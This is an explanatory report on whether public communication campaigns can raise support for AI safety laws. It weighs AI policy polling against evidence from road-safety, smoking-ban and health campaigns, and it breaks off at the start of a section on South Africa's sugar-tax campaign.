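# Can public communication campaigns build support for AI safety rules?

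## What a campaign can change, and what people already think of AI rules

A public communication campaign is a planned series of messages, spread through advertising or the press, that aims to change what many people think or do. Governments have run such campaigns for decades to get drivers to wear seat belts and smokers to quit, and interest groups run them to win support for laws. In the last few years, researchers, charities and advocacy groups have campaigned about artificial intelligence (AI) through open letters, films, advertisements and press work. Many of them want AI safety rules, which are laws that bind the developers of advanced AI. Such laws could, for example, require developers to test a model before release, report dangerous incidents, submit to audits, keep the ability to shut a system down, or pause development. Some campaigners are motivated by existential risk from AI,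 the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree about how likely that is.

Few studies directly measure whether public communication campaigns build support for AI safety rules. Researchers know much more about road safety and health campaigns, which they have evaluated for far longer.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed AI safety laws, none of which halts development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to the trade news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028,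 which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots), restrict their sale and fine their providers.

### The chain from a message to a law

A campaign for a law has to succeed at several steps. People must come across the message (exposure). It must change what they believe, for example about how dangerous AI is (belief), and the new belief must lead them to favour a particular rule (policy support). They must then care about the rule enough for it to compete with issues such as prices or health care when they vote (salience). Some of them must act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative (mobilisation). Legislators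 must then respond by passing the law.

A campaign's effect shrinks at each step between reaching people and getting them to act. Suppose a hypothetical campaign's advertisements reach 40% of adults and raise support by 4 percentage points among them. Support in the whole population then rises by 1.6 points. If one in twenty of those new supporters writes to a representative, the campaign has produced letters from eight in every ten thousand adults. That might still be enough to matter in a close vote, but reach alone is a poor guide to how many people will write.

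Exposure to a campaign is hard to measure. Evaluators often measure campaign awareness, the share of people who remember or recognise a campaign, and compare those people with everyone else. But people who already care about a subject are more likely to notice messages about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) gives a hint of this. It used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023 to build a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Whether people had heard of the EU's planned AI rules depended mainly on their interest in AI and on whether they looked for information. Whether they wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on their political leaning and on whether they thought the EU's rules were strict enough. So making more people aware of a rule need not make more people want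 it. However, the researchers assumed that exposure shapes opinion and not the reverse, so the map cannot show which came first.

Belief and policy support are more closely related, but neither can be used as a measure of the other. In the spring 2026 survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the United States said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Quite a few people want more regulation without being frightened, so a campaign may not need to frighten them.

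Campaigners worry most about the gap between support and action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that warnings about extinction had by then received about three years of heavy publicity, and that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet no mass mobilisation followed. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues openly for mobilising the public, so the researchers were reporting a result they would not have wanted. They explain it by arguing that talk of extinction is the wrong message, but the absence of protest cannot establish that. People may have stayed at home for many other reasons, including having more pressing things to worry about.

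### How researchers measure a change in opinion

Most results in this field are given in percentage points. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 54%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 8 percent, since 4 is 8% of 50. A campaign that wants to sound effective will be tempted to report the larger number.

Points work when everyone answers yes or no. Many studies use scales instead, from 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and researchers who want to pool them need a common unit. The usual one is the standardised mean difference, or SMD:

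SMD = (average in the group that saw the message − average in the group that did not) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. Suppose support on a 5-point scale averages 3.50 without a message and 3.62 with it, and the standard deviation is 1.2. The SMD is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 0.12 ÷ 1.2, or 0.1. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share saying yes. At 50% support that is 0.5, so a rise of 4 percentage points is an SMD of 0.08. This is below the 0.2 that counts as "small" under the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, but in a country with 200 million adults it represents 8 million people, and many votes are decided by smaller margins.

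How far to trust a result depends on what the researchers compared. In a randomised study, chance decides who sees the message, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including age, party and prior interest. If their answers then differ by more than luck can explain, the message must be the cause. A survey experiment is a cheaper kind of randomised study in which respondents read or watch something on a screen and answer questions straight afterwards. It is good evidence of whether a message *can* move people who pay attention to it, but much weaker evidence of whether an advertisement will move people who are busy with something else. The number of respondents matters too. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the measured gap has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so a study of that size can easily miss a true effect of 4 points.

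A before-and-after comparison is weaker because it surveys opinion before and after a campaign with no unexposed group for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports answers to the same questions put to Americans twice in 2026, though the center ran no campaign. Between February–March and June–July, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 6.9 to 16.6 points, so chance in drawing the sample is not a plausible explanation. If an advocacy group had been advertising against data centers that spring, it could have claimed credit for the whole rise, and nothing in the two surveys would have contradicted it. Over the same months, the share saying the government had done too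 little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%, with an interval of −2.1 to +7.2 points, which is compatible with a modest rise or no change.

### What people say about AI rules

Americans lean heavily towards regulating AI regardless of who runs the poll, but how heavily depends on the question. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows this best. The AI Policy Institute, a US group that polls on AI, designed and ran this survey of 1,007 likely voters itself on 10 and 11 June 2026. Most of the questions made people choose between two policies.

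| What voters had to choose between or judge | First option, or in favour | Second option, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
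| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% |

Across the eight wordings that the institute counts as tests of federal oversight, support ranges from 59% to 78%. Wording alone accounts for this 19-point range, which is several times larger than the 4-point effect in the examples above. The most striking case is a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. It won 63% when the alternative was no regulation but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards, so advocates and opponents of a pause could both quote the survey accurately.

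The 86% support for an off switch came from a question that asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. This format is known to inflate agreement, because some people say yes to most things. The statement also didn't mention how the switch would work or any downsides, so it is hard to see why anyone would disagree.

Another limitation is that the institute recruited respondents through opt-in web panels, made up of people who sign up to take surveys. Its stated margin of ±4.2 points does not account for how these people differ from everyone else. The institute reports that in 2023 it paid the pollster YouGov to repeat a set of its questions and got similar results.

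Other organisations have found similar support. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling firm Verasight paid for itself, 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. The published answers to the disclosure question add up to 100% without any "not sure", so even people with no view seem to have picked a side. Verasight did offer a no-opinion answer when it asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

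The Annenberg surveys are the most reliable of the three because they used a panel recruited by random sampling. Their question was also more general: whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 68% of 1,320 adults answered "too little" and 8% "too much", even though the question offered a middle option and did not describe an appealing policy.

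These polls differ on how far apart the parties are. The AI Policy Institute found Democrats and Republicans only two to six points apart on its main safety items; for the off switch it was 88% and 83%. On the Annenberg Public Policy Center's question the gap was 22 points, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying "too little". The most likely reason is that people answering the second question were judging the government, which in 2026 meant a Republican administration. Democrats and Republicans who agree on a rule in the abstract may stop agreeing once one party's president signs or vetoes it. For now AI is less partisan than most subjects. When the centre asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump, the gap between the parties was narrowest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points.

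Voters are also unsure who should regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China, but there was little agreement about who should be in charge (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

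### High support, low salience

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI came low on people's lists of important problems, below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health.

American polls since then have mostly agreed, though the results depend on how the question is asked, as they do for support. When AP-NORC (2025) asked adults in December 2025 to name up to five problems for the government to work on in the coming year, AI was not among the ten most common answers. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a May poll of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts, 1% picked AI as the top priority for Congress. The figure was higher when AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults in October 2026 which issues were among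 the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. So about a third of adults will say that AI matters to their vote if a pollster mentions it, but hardly anyone ranks it first.

The same article reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of adults backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. That is about 50 points higher than the 35%.

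In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Inflation got 93%, while AI and data centers together got 6%. A legislator whose staff think this way has little reason to fear losing votes by supporting or opposing an AI bill. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions settle issues the public is not paying attention to, and they expect this to favour the technology companies, which have money and lobbyists.

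The record so far only partly fits that expectation. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all passed their laws while AI sat near the bottom of lists like these, so a law can pass without mass salience if enough legislators want one. But low salience leaves such laws unprotected afterwards. In June 2026, federal proposals to stop states from regulating AI were circulating. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents liked the idea, but that will not stop Congress if no member's seat depends on it.

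Verasight found 89% in favour of disclosing safety tests, so a campaign for disclosure could add at most 11 points. A good one might add two or three, mostly from people who will not act on their new opinion. A campaign has far more room to increase how many people think about AI when they vote and how firmly they hold the view they already have. Only 55% *strongly* supported disclosure, and the 56% who could not say whom to trust on a model's safety may be easy to sway once an opponent starts advertising. A campaign for a pause still has to win a majority, since the June figures show that most voters prefer mandatory standards to a pause when that is an option.

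## Road safety: campaigns, enforcement, and opinion once a law is in force

Police record crashes whether or not a campaign is running, so researchers can test road safety campaigns against firmer evidence than survey answers. However, Hoekstra and Wegman (2011) point out in *Improving the effectiveness of road safety campaigns* that only a fraction of campaigns are thoroughly evaluated. Most evaluations measure whether people drove more safely. A smaller group of surveys tracked what people thought of a law, such as a smoking ban or a road charge, before and after it took effect. These surveys are more directly relevant to AI rules, but the driving studies show how much of a campaign's apparent success can be due to police enforcement.

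### How far campaigns reduce crashes

The best single estimate comes from *Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents* (Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa, 2011), which pooled 119 results from 67 studies from 12 countries, published between 1975 and 2007. On average, accidents fell by 9% (95% confidence interval 6% to 12%).

The three researchers explain how they reached that figure in a chapter of *A theoretical approach to assess road safety campaigns* by Adamos, Ausserer and colleagues (2009). For each campaign they calculated a ratio:

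ratio = (crashes after ÷ crashes before, where the campaign ran) ÷ (crashes after ÷ crashes before, in a comparison area)

Suppose crashes in a hypothetical town fall from 400 to 360 while a similar town without the campaign stays at 400. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 1, or 0.9, which means 10% fewer crashes. Each result gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where the letters stand for the four crash counts, so the weight here is about 97. Two towns with a tenth as many crashes would get a weight of about 10, because a few more or fewer crashes could change their result. The researchers convert all the ratios to logarithms and take the weighted average to get the pooled estimate.

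Evaluators and journals are more likely to publish results from campaigns that worked than from ones that failed, so published results tend to overstate the benefits. Phillips and colleagues checked for this by plotting each result against its weight. If no studies were missing, the results would scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but there was a gap where campaigns with little benefit, or with more crashes afterwards, should have been. They filled it using a procedure called trim-and-fill, which estimates how many results are missing and adds that many artificial ones by copying the most extreme favourable results and reversing their sign. The correction cut the estimated reduction in crashes from 12% to 9%.

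They were also cautious in choosing a statistical model that allows a campaign's true effect to differ from place to place, which widens the interval. Still, 9% may be too high. The accident figures come from a database of 437 results that also covers outcomes such as speeding and seat belt use, and more than half of the 437 had no comparison group. Where cars and roads were becoming safer anyway, an evaluation without a comparison group counts the whole fall in accidents as the campaign's effect. Another weakness is that trim-and-fill treats any lopsidedness in the results as a sign of unpublished failures, when it might instead arise because small campaigns work better than large ones.

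Phillips and colleagues also found that accidents fell further where campaigners reached people personally, for example through group discussions or letters addressed by name, and where they put the message at the roadside. Campaigns about drink-driving did better than others. In some of the analyses, police enforcement and campaigns shorter than a month were also associated with larger effects. The researchers think a message works best when it reaches drivers close to when they could act on it.

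However, these features were not assigned at random, and an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers found that posters and billboards were associated with *smaller* effects, so the list only suggests what to try.

### Advertising with and without police

The earlier analysis, *Effects of information campaigns on behaviour and road accidents* (Vaa, Assum and colleagues, 2004), came from Norway's Institute of Transport Economics. Vaa and colleagues used only evaluations with a control or comparison group, which left 86 results from 30 studies. Overall, they estimated 8.9% fewer accidents during the campaign period, almost the same as the later estimate. They then grouped the campaigns by what accompanied the publicity.

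| Type of campaign | Change in accidents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mass media campaign alone | +0.9% | −8.6% to +11.7% |
| Campaign with police enforcement | −12.7% | −18.9% to −6.2% |
| Campaign with enforcement and education | −14.2% | −22.0% to −4.9% |
| Local campaign addressed to people personally | −39.3% | −56.0% to −17.4% |

Advertising alone made no detectable difference. Its interval includes a fall of 8%, so a small benefit is possible, but that interval overlaps only slightly with the one for campaigns backed by police enforcement. The 39% figure for local campaigns is based on few results, and a method that depends on talking to people is hard to extend to a whole country.

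When Vaa and colleagues put all the features into one model, however, whether a campaign came with enforcement made little difference, while whether it was Australian or Dutch made a large one. They suspect that the country variables had absorbed the effect of enforcement, since all the Dutch campaigns came with speed enforcement and most of the Australian ones with random breath tests. Faus, Alonso and colleagues (2021) reviewed 27 evaluations in *Are Traffic Announcements Really Effective?* and were slightly more positive about advertising. They concluded that advertisements have some effect alone and substantially more alongside legislation or education.

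Elder, Shults and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving* (2004) appears to contradict the Norwegian result. Across the eight studies that met their standards, the median fall in alcohol-related crashes was 13%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 6% and 14%. They excluded campaigns that coincided with a police crackdown unless the evaluators had used a statistical model to separate the two effects, so the 13% is meant to be the contribution of the advertising.

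The disagreement is mostly explained by where these campaigns ran. Police in those places were generally already enforcing drink-driving laws hard, and they continued to do so. In South Australia, for instance, the advertisements publicised roadside breath tests that had been going on for several years. So Elder and colleagues measured what publicity adds to steady policing, whereas the first row of the Norwegian table covers publicity alone. Elder and colleagues say that the same campaigns might not have worked elsewhere.

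One of their cases gives unusually direct evidence that a campaign's effect depends on how much of it people see. Wichita, Kansas, showed a set of drink-driving advertisements in paid airtime, while Kansas City showed the same ones in free public service slots. Audiences in Kansas City saw about half as much of the campaign, and its estimated effect there was about half as large.

Other studies in the review are less reliable. In Vermont, the evaluators recorded a net fall of 158% in the share of drivers who were drunk, although a share cannot fall by more than 100%. They reached this figure by adding a 37% fall in the campaign counties to a 121% rise in the comparison counties, both measured on very small samples. Critics of a famous Australian campaign that showed graphic crashes argued that more police checkpoints and an economic downturn could explain part of its success. The College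 of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, judges in its summary of the research that mass media campaigns have no overall impact on alcohol-related crashes, although some studies suggest a decrease.

Elder and colleagues also describe a study that is more relevant to AI campaigners than any of the eight. It examined American news coverage of drink-driving from 1978 to 1996, when alcohol-related crashes declined. Coverage and crashes were correlated, but new laws accounted for most of the correlation. News reports seem to have affected crashes mainly by prompting legislators to act, and much less by persuading drivers directly. The study was observational, so whatever made drink-driving newsworthy may also have influenced legislators.

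### Click It or Ticket

The clearest comparison of publicity and policing comes from "Click It or Ticket", a seat belt programme in the United States. Advertisements warn drivers and passengers, and then police spend two weeks fining people who don't wear a belt. *Evaluation of Click It or Ticket Model Programs* (Solomon, Ulmer and Preusser, 2002) compared 18 states during the May 2002 drive. All of them stepped up enforcement, but they bought different amounts of advertising.

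Ten states ran the full programme, with television and radio advertisements warning that drivers would be ticketed. They spent between 6 and 33 cents per resident on airtime. Four others bought some advertising but didn't follow the full model, for example because they used only a little radio or enforced for just four days. The last four bought no advertising, although some received free airtime. Roadside observers counted how many people in the front seats wore belts. The ticket rates in the table are simple averages of the states' own rates.

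| States | Belt use before | Belt use after | Change in points | Tickets per 10,000 residents | Had heard of a special police effort, after the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paid advertising (10) | 68.5% | 77.1% | +8.6 | 22.5 | 59% |
| Limited paid advertising (4) | 70.3% | 73.0% | +2.7 | 10.8 | 34% |
| No paid advertising (4) | 77.2% | 77.7% | +0.5 | 21.8 | 25% |

In the states without paid advertising, police wrote tickets at almost the same rate as in the ten full-programme states, but few people had heard about the enforcement and belt use barely changed. The ten full-programme states measured belt use at each stage of the drive. It rose only modestly while only the advertisements were running, and the large increases came once police started writing tickets.

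The comparison has several flaws. The federal agency that promoted the programme asked states whether they wanted to run it instead of assigning them at random, and it also paid for the evaluation. Belt use in the comparison states started 8.7 points higher, which left fewer people to persuade, although Washington and Texas started above 80% and still gained 8.7 and 5.9 points. Only one of the four comparison states, New York, made full statewide counts both before and after. Ohio, whose slogan "What's Holding You Back?" did not mention tickets, gained 6.1 points, more than several states that ran the full programme. The eight-point gap between the groups is too large to dismiss because of these flaws, but its exact size is unreliable.

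The mechanism is deterrence. Drivers weigh the nuisance of the belt against the size of the fine and how likely they believe they are to get one. In May 2002 police across the 18 states wrote about 250,000 tickets, or 18 for every 10,000 residents. Even in Indiana, which had one of the highest rates, only one resident in 250 got a ticket, so nearly everyone who started wearing a belt did so without being fined. Before the drive, the share of people who strongly agreed that police were writing more tickets than a few months earlier averaged between 12% and 18% across the three groups of states. In the states with full advertising, it rose to nearly 40%.

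Publicity therefore makes a small risk of being caught seem large, though drivers who never see any police will presumably stop believing it. North Carolina's earlier experience with its seat belt law fits this account. According to Solomon and colleagues, the state passed the law in 1986, and belt use reached 78% soon after police began issuing tickets. By mid-1993 it had fallen to 65%, although the law was still in force. A well-publicised round of enforcement raised it to 81% by July 1994.

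For the Labor Day holiday in 2006, the US government spent about $10 million on advertisements warning that police would arrest drunk drivers. The evaluation that Faus and colleagues summarise found that more people knew about the crackdown and slightly more expected drunk drivers to be arrested, but drivers reported no change in how often they drove after drinking.

The effects of policing and publicity also depend on the type of offence. Hoekstra and Wegman describe a study in which each reduced drink-driving independently, but only the combination reduced speeding. One explanation they give is that drivers often see speeding fines as a way for governments to raise money. Publicity about the damage speeding does may have made the fines seem more justified.

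### Opinion before and after a law takes effect

The evidence so far concerns whether people obey a law, which is different from whether they approve of it. The most instructive case on approval is a charge that most people initially disliked.

Stockholm tried out a congestion charge from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid the equivalent of €1 to €2 each time they crossed a cordon around the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014), the small Green party demanded the trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, even though Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. A heated debate followed, and attitudes became more negative between the decision and the start of the trial. Congestion then fell sharply, and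 over the following years public opinion went from two thirds against the charge to more than two thirds in favour.

The size of the early part of that change depends on the poll. KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging* (2014), from Stockholm's technical university, puts support before the start at 30%. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) cites a poll that found 43% among the city's voters just before the trial. In the wider region, support for the experiment fell between 2004 and 2005, then reached 54% in the last poll of the trial period, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016). Seven weeks after the trial ended, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, or 52% according to ACCESS Magazine. The gain by then was between 9 and 23 points, though the pollsters had not all asked the same people the same question. The magazine Corporate Knights mentions a 2007 poll with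 support at 66%.

Smoking bans offer more cases. Ireland introduced the first national law against smoking in indoor public places and workplaces in 2004, and other countries followed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports surveys of smokers and non-smokers before the law and at two points afterwards. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* gives figures for employees there. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* (Boderie, Sheikh and colleagues, 2023) reviews 12 studies of newer bans in places such as parks, campuses and shared housing. The last six rows of the table come from that review. Each figure is the share of people in favour.

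| Smoking ban | Who answered | Before | First survey after | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces, France | Smokers | 41.5% | 54.3% | 68.5% |
| Workplaces, France | Non-smokers | 52.9% | 62.1% | 73.4% |
| All workplaces, Shanghai | Employees | 75.8% | 87.3% | |
| Public transport stops | Smokers and non-smokers | 78.3% | 93.5% | |
| Public parks | General public | 52%, then 46% | 47% | |
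| Public beaches | General public | 48%, then 44% | 50% | |
| Shared housing | Smokers | 26.0% | 22.9% | 29.4% |
| Prisons | Prisoners | 25.0% | 27.3% | |
| Prisons | Staff | 79.0%, then 69.9% | 83.7% | |

Support rose 27 points among French smokers, more than among non-smokers, even though the law restricted only smokers. Results elsewhere are mixed. In Boderie and colleagues' review, support rose significantly in six of the 12 studies and did not change significantly in the other six.

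The reviewers suggest that support often did not rise because it was already high. That fits shared housing, where around 87% of non-smokers favoured the ban before it started. It doesn't fit parks and beaches, where about half the public favoured the ban both before and after it started, or prisons, where three quarters of prisoners still did not like the ban.

Most of these surveys are before-and-after comparisons, and smoking was losing favour in many countries for other reasons. The survey at transport stops came eight years after the previous one, and many other things could have changed opinion in that time. Only one of the 12 studies had a comparison site. It asked people at two universities, one of which banned smoking on campus, to rate a campus smoking ban on a five-point scale where lower numbers are more favourable. The average moved from 2.52 to 1.71 at the university with the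 ban and from 2.59 to 2.63 at the other. With a standard deviation of about 1.5, the net change is an SMD of roughly 0.57, several times larger than most message effects that campaigners hope for. A campus population is small and self-selected, but this is better evidence than the French figures that the ban itself changed opinion.

The obvious reason a law would win people over is that they find it works better, or burdens them less, than they had feared. Stockholm's drivers could see that the streets were emptier, and bar owners who had predicted ruin could check their takings.

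Hess and Börjesson (2019) doubt that this is the main reason. They used nearly identical surveys in four cities, two in Sweden, one in Finland and one in France, to ask how people would vote in a hypothetical referendum on road charges. The underlying attitudes that explained people's answers were very similar in all four. If living with charges had changed what people thought about traffic or their own interests, those attitudes should have differed between cities. Hess and Börjesson conclude that people tend to accept whatever arrangement is already in place. The evidence is indirect because it rests on comparing cities. But if people would come to accept almost any rule that stayed in force, rising support does not show that they have judged the rule to be good.

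Published surveys also cover only laws that lasted long enough to be studied, so a rule withdrawn within months because of public anger would seldom appear in a table like this one. Support can also fall steeply before a law takes effect. Among prison staff, support for the ban fell from 79% when it was only an idea to 70% when it was about to begin, and the Stockholm charge lost support in the same way. Politicians who pass such a law therefore face their worst polls just before it begins.

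### What carries over to AI rules

Seat belt laws bind millions of drivers, and advertising is the cheapest way to tell them that police are watching. AI safety rules bind a small number of companies, whose lawyers read the law, so they do not need advertisements to learn about it. Companies can still be deterred, since a developer may skip a safety test if it expects no audit, but the deterrence would have to come from audits and fines. In the Norwegian analysis, campaigns combined with police enforcement reduced accidents by about 13%, but that result does not apply to an AI campaign aimed at the public. The closest comparison in the table is the mass media campaign that ran alone.

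That comparison is somewhat unfair to AI campaigners. A driver who has changed her mind may still speed when she is late, so an advertisement can shift opinion without preventing a crash. But Phillips and colleagues also looked at opinion in their 2009 chapter. The share of people who recalled a campaign more than doubled, while the share with a favourable attitude to road safety rose by about 5%, which is within the range of chance. Those questions were about road safety in general, not support for a law, but the result is a reason not to count recall as persuasion, a mistake that an AI campaign with a memorable film could easily make.

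The American history of drink-driving offers a more hopeful precedent, because news coverage there prompted legislators to pass laws. An AI campaign could work the same way without persuading many voters, and the AI laws already in force passed while few voters were thinking about the subject. However, legislators dealing with drink-driving could meet bereaved parents from their own districts, and the police counted the deaths each year. Warnings about future AI systems have no bereaved families or annual death counts to support them.

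A rule in force may also help by letting people check the predictions made about it. Opponents of AI safety rules typically say that they will drive companies away or slow down useful products. If the companies are still there after a year or two, that argument gets weaker. Benefits are harder to show. Stockholm's residents noticed when the queues shortened, but voters see nothing when a required test prevents a disaster. Regulators could make some of the benefits visible by publishing the faults that tests and audits find before release, though the public might not pay attention to such reports.

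If Hess and Börjesson are right, support may grow even without visible benefits, because people will get used to the rule. But measures that are already popular, such as mandatory safety standards, have little room to gain support. Smoking bans that started with more than 80% support typically gained only a few points.

Support for a pause, which most voters like less than mandatory standards, has far more room to grow, as support for the Stockholm charge had. But drivers in Stockholm got faster journeys in return for a small charge. Under a pause, people who use AI at work would wait longer for better tools, and the public would still disagree about what danger it had averted. Road charges and smoking bans are therefore weak evidence of how opinion would respond to a pause.

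Stockholm also suggests letting people live with a policy before they vote on it. Its politicians acted against public opinion, limited the experiment to seven months and then held a vote. An AI rule with a fixed review date would give voters a similar chance to judge from experience, if the regulator published enough information. Opponents would have their best opportunity earlier, between the law's passage and its first day in force, when people can imagine the costs but have not yet seen them. The new AI safety laws in New York and Illinois are in that interval until 1 January 2027.

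## Health campaigns, and campaigns to win support for a law

Health campaigns target a wider range of behaviour than road safety campaigns, from smoking to cancer screening, and researchers have pooled their results several times. Most of those results concern what people do. Fewer studies have tested whether a campaign changed what people want their government to do. The two most useful come from South Africa and Jamaica, where health groups advertised to win support for a sugary drinks tax that the industry opposed. An AI campaign would face much the same task, because it would also ask the public to support a law that binds powerful companies.

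### How much health campaigns change behaviour

Snyder and Hamilton (2000), in *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, pooled 48 American campaigns. The average correlation (r) between being reached by a campaign and doing what it asked was 0.09, where 0 means that people the campaign reached behaved no differently from everyone else. They translate this average as roughly 9% more people doing what the campaign asked.

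That translation works when about half of people already behave as recommended. An r of 0.09 then corresponds to 54.5% of the people a campaign reached behaving as recommended, compared with 45.5% of an equal number it missed. This is a gap of 9 percentage points, or an SMD of 0.18. If only one person in ten behaves as recommended, the same r corresponds to a gap of about 5 points.

In American campaigns, the effect size (r) is about 0.15 for seat belts, 0.09 for drinking, 0.05 for smoking and 0.04 for cancer screening. Seat belt campaigns probably have the largest effect because police were writing tickets at the same time. Across studies published up to 2012 that tracked communities without a campaign for comparison, the average is only 0.05 for behaviour and 0.10 for knowledge. Too few of those studies measured attitudes to calculate an average, so this large literature contains little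 evidence about opinion.

In *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, a 2010 review in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Wakefield, Loken and Hornik judged the evidence topic by topic and did not calculate an average.

| Behaviour | What campaigners are up against | Evidence that campaigns help |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Addiction, marketing, price, social norms | Strong |
| Seat belts and drink-driving | Alcohol marketing and price, among others | Strong when police enforce the law |
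| Cervical cancer screening | Lack of screening services | Moderate, alongside other programmes |
| Vaccination | Lack of access to vaccines | Moderate |
| Diet | Food marketing, price, lack of fresh food | Moderate when the campaign promotes specific foods |
| Alcohol use | Marketing, price, social norms, addiction | Little |
| Sun exposure | Fashion for tanning | Insufficient |

The reviewers drew several conditions for success from this record. A campaign needs enough money to put its message in front of most people repeatedly for as long as the opposing influences last. When tobacco campaigns stopped, their benefits tended to fade. People also need a way to act on the message. Campaigns for cervical screening raised attendance where clinics offered tests and sent reminder letters, but had little or no detectable effect where no organised screening existed. Laws that support the change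 help too. Campaigns also prompt one-off acts, such as vaccination, more easily than they change habits, such as diet.

Some of these conditions favour a campaign for a law. Signing a petition is a one-off act and doesn't require overcoming an addiction. But a petition needs a specific demand. A bill that legislators are about to vote on is the equivalent of an open clinic in a health campaign. Without such a bill, new supporters have little to do, and their support has to last until one appears.

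More recent summaries are no more positive. NIHR Evidence, a British service that summarises health research, describes the evidence as mixed, with some effect on smoking, physical activity and sexual health. *New Publications Show Health Communication Works*, from the Community Guide, an American collection of evidence reviews, repeats the argument that campaigns used alone seldom change behaviour much. The Guide therefore examined campaigns that also distributed a health product. Nearly all the diet and exercise campaigns that Wakefield and colleagues covered were combined with other programmes, so the effect of the advertising is hard to isolate.

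### From changing behaviour to changing policy

Wakefield and colleagues also describe an indirect way that campaigns could work. A campaign about second-hand smoke might fail to persuade smokers to quit, yet increase public support for a ban on smoking in certain places, and the ban might then lead smokers to quit. They offer this as an illustration and do not measure the effect.

*Using media to impact health policy-making* (Bou-Karroum, El-Jardali and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence on whether planned media work changes health policy. The review excluded studies that measured only public opinion. Out of 13,674 records, it kept ten evaluations and eleven case studies. The reviewers judged all ten evaluations to be at high risk of bias, mostly because something other than the media work could explain the results.

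One of the better examples came from Florida, where a state programme promoted a youth anti-smoking group to reporters. Counties where the group got more news coverage were more likely to make shops put cigarettes behind the counter, even after the evaluators allowed for local organising and tobacco marketing. In Northland, New Zealand, health officials campaigned for adding fluoride to drinking water. Surveys then found 53% and 56% in favour in two districts, and the evaluators say this simple majority led directly to the council's decision to go ahead. Public support can settle a question when a local council has decided to be guided by it, but national legislators rarely make that commitment.

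Evaluators of a California programme surveyed associations of community clinics that had spent several years on press work, websites and broadcast interviews. Of the groups surveyed, 95% rated this work as effective at making policymakers aware of their issues, but only 20% said it had won them a change in policy or more funding. The groups were rating their own work, so even the 20% may be too high. Media attention can also hurt a bill's chances. In Louisiana, the alcohol bills that failed had all received intense coverage, though reporters would cover contentious bills anyway.

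### South Africa's campaign for a sugar tax

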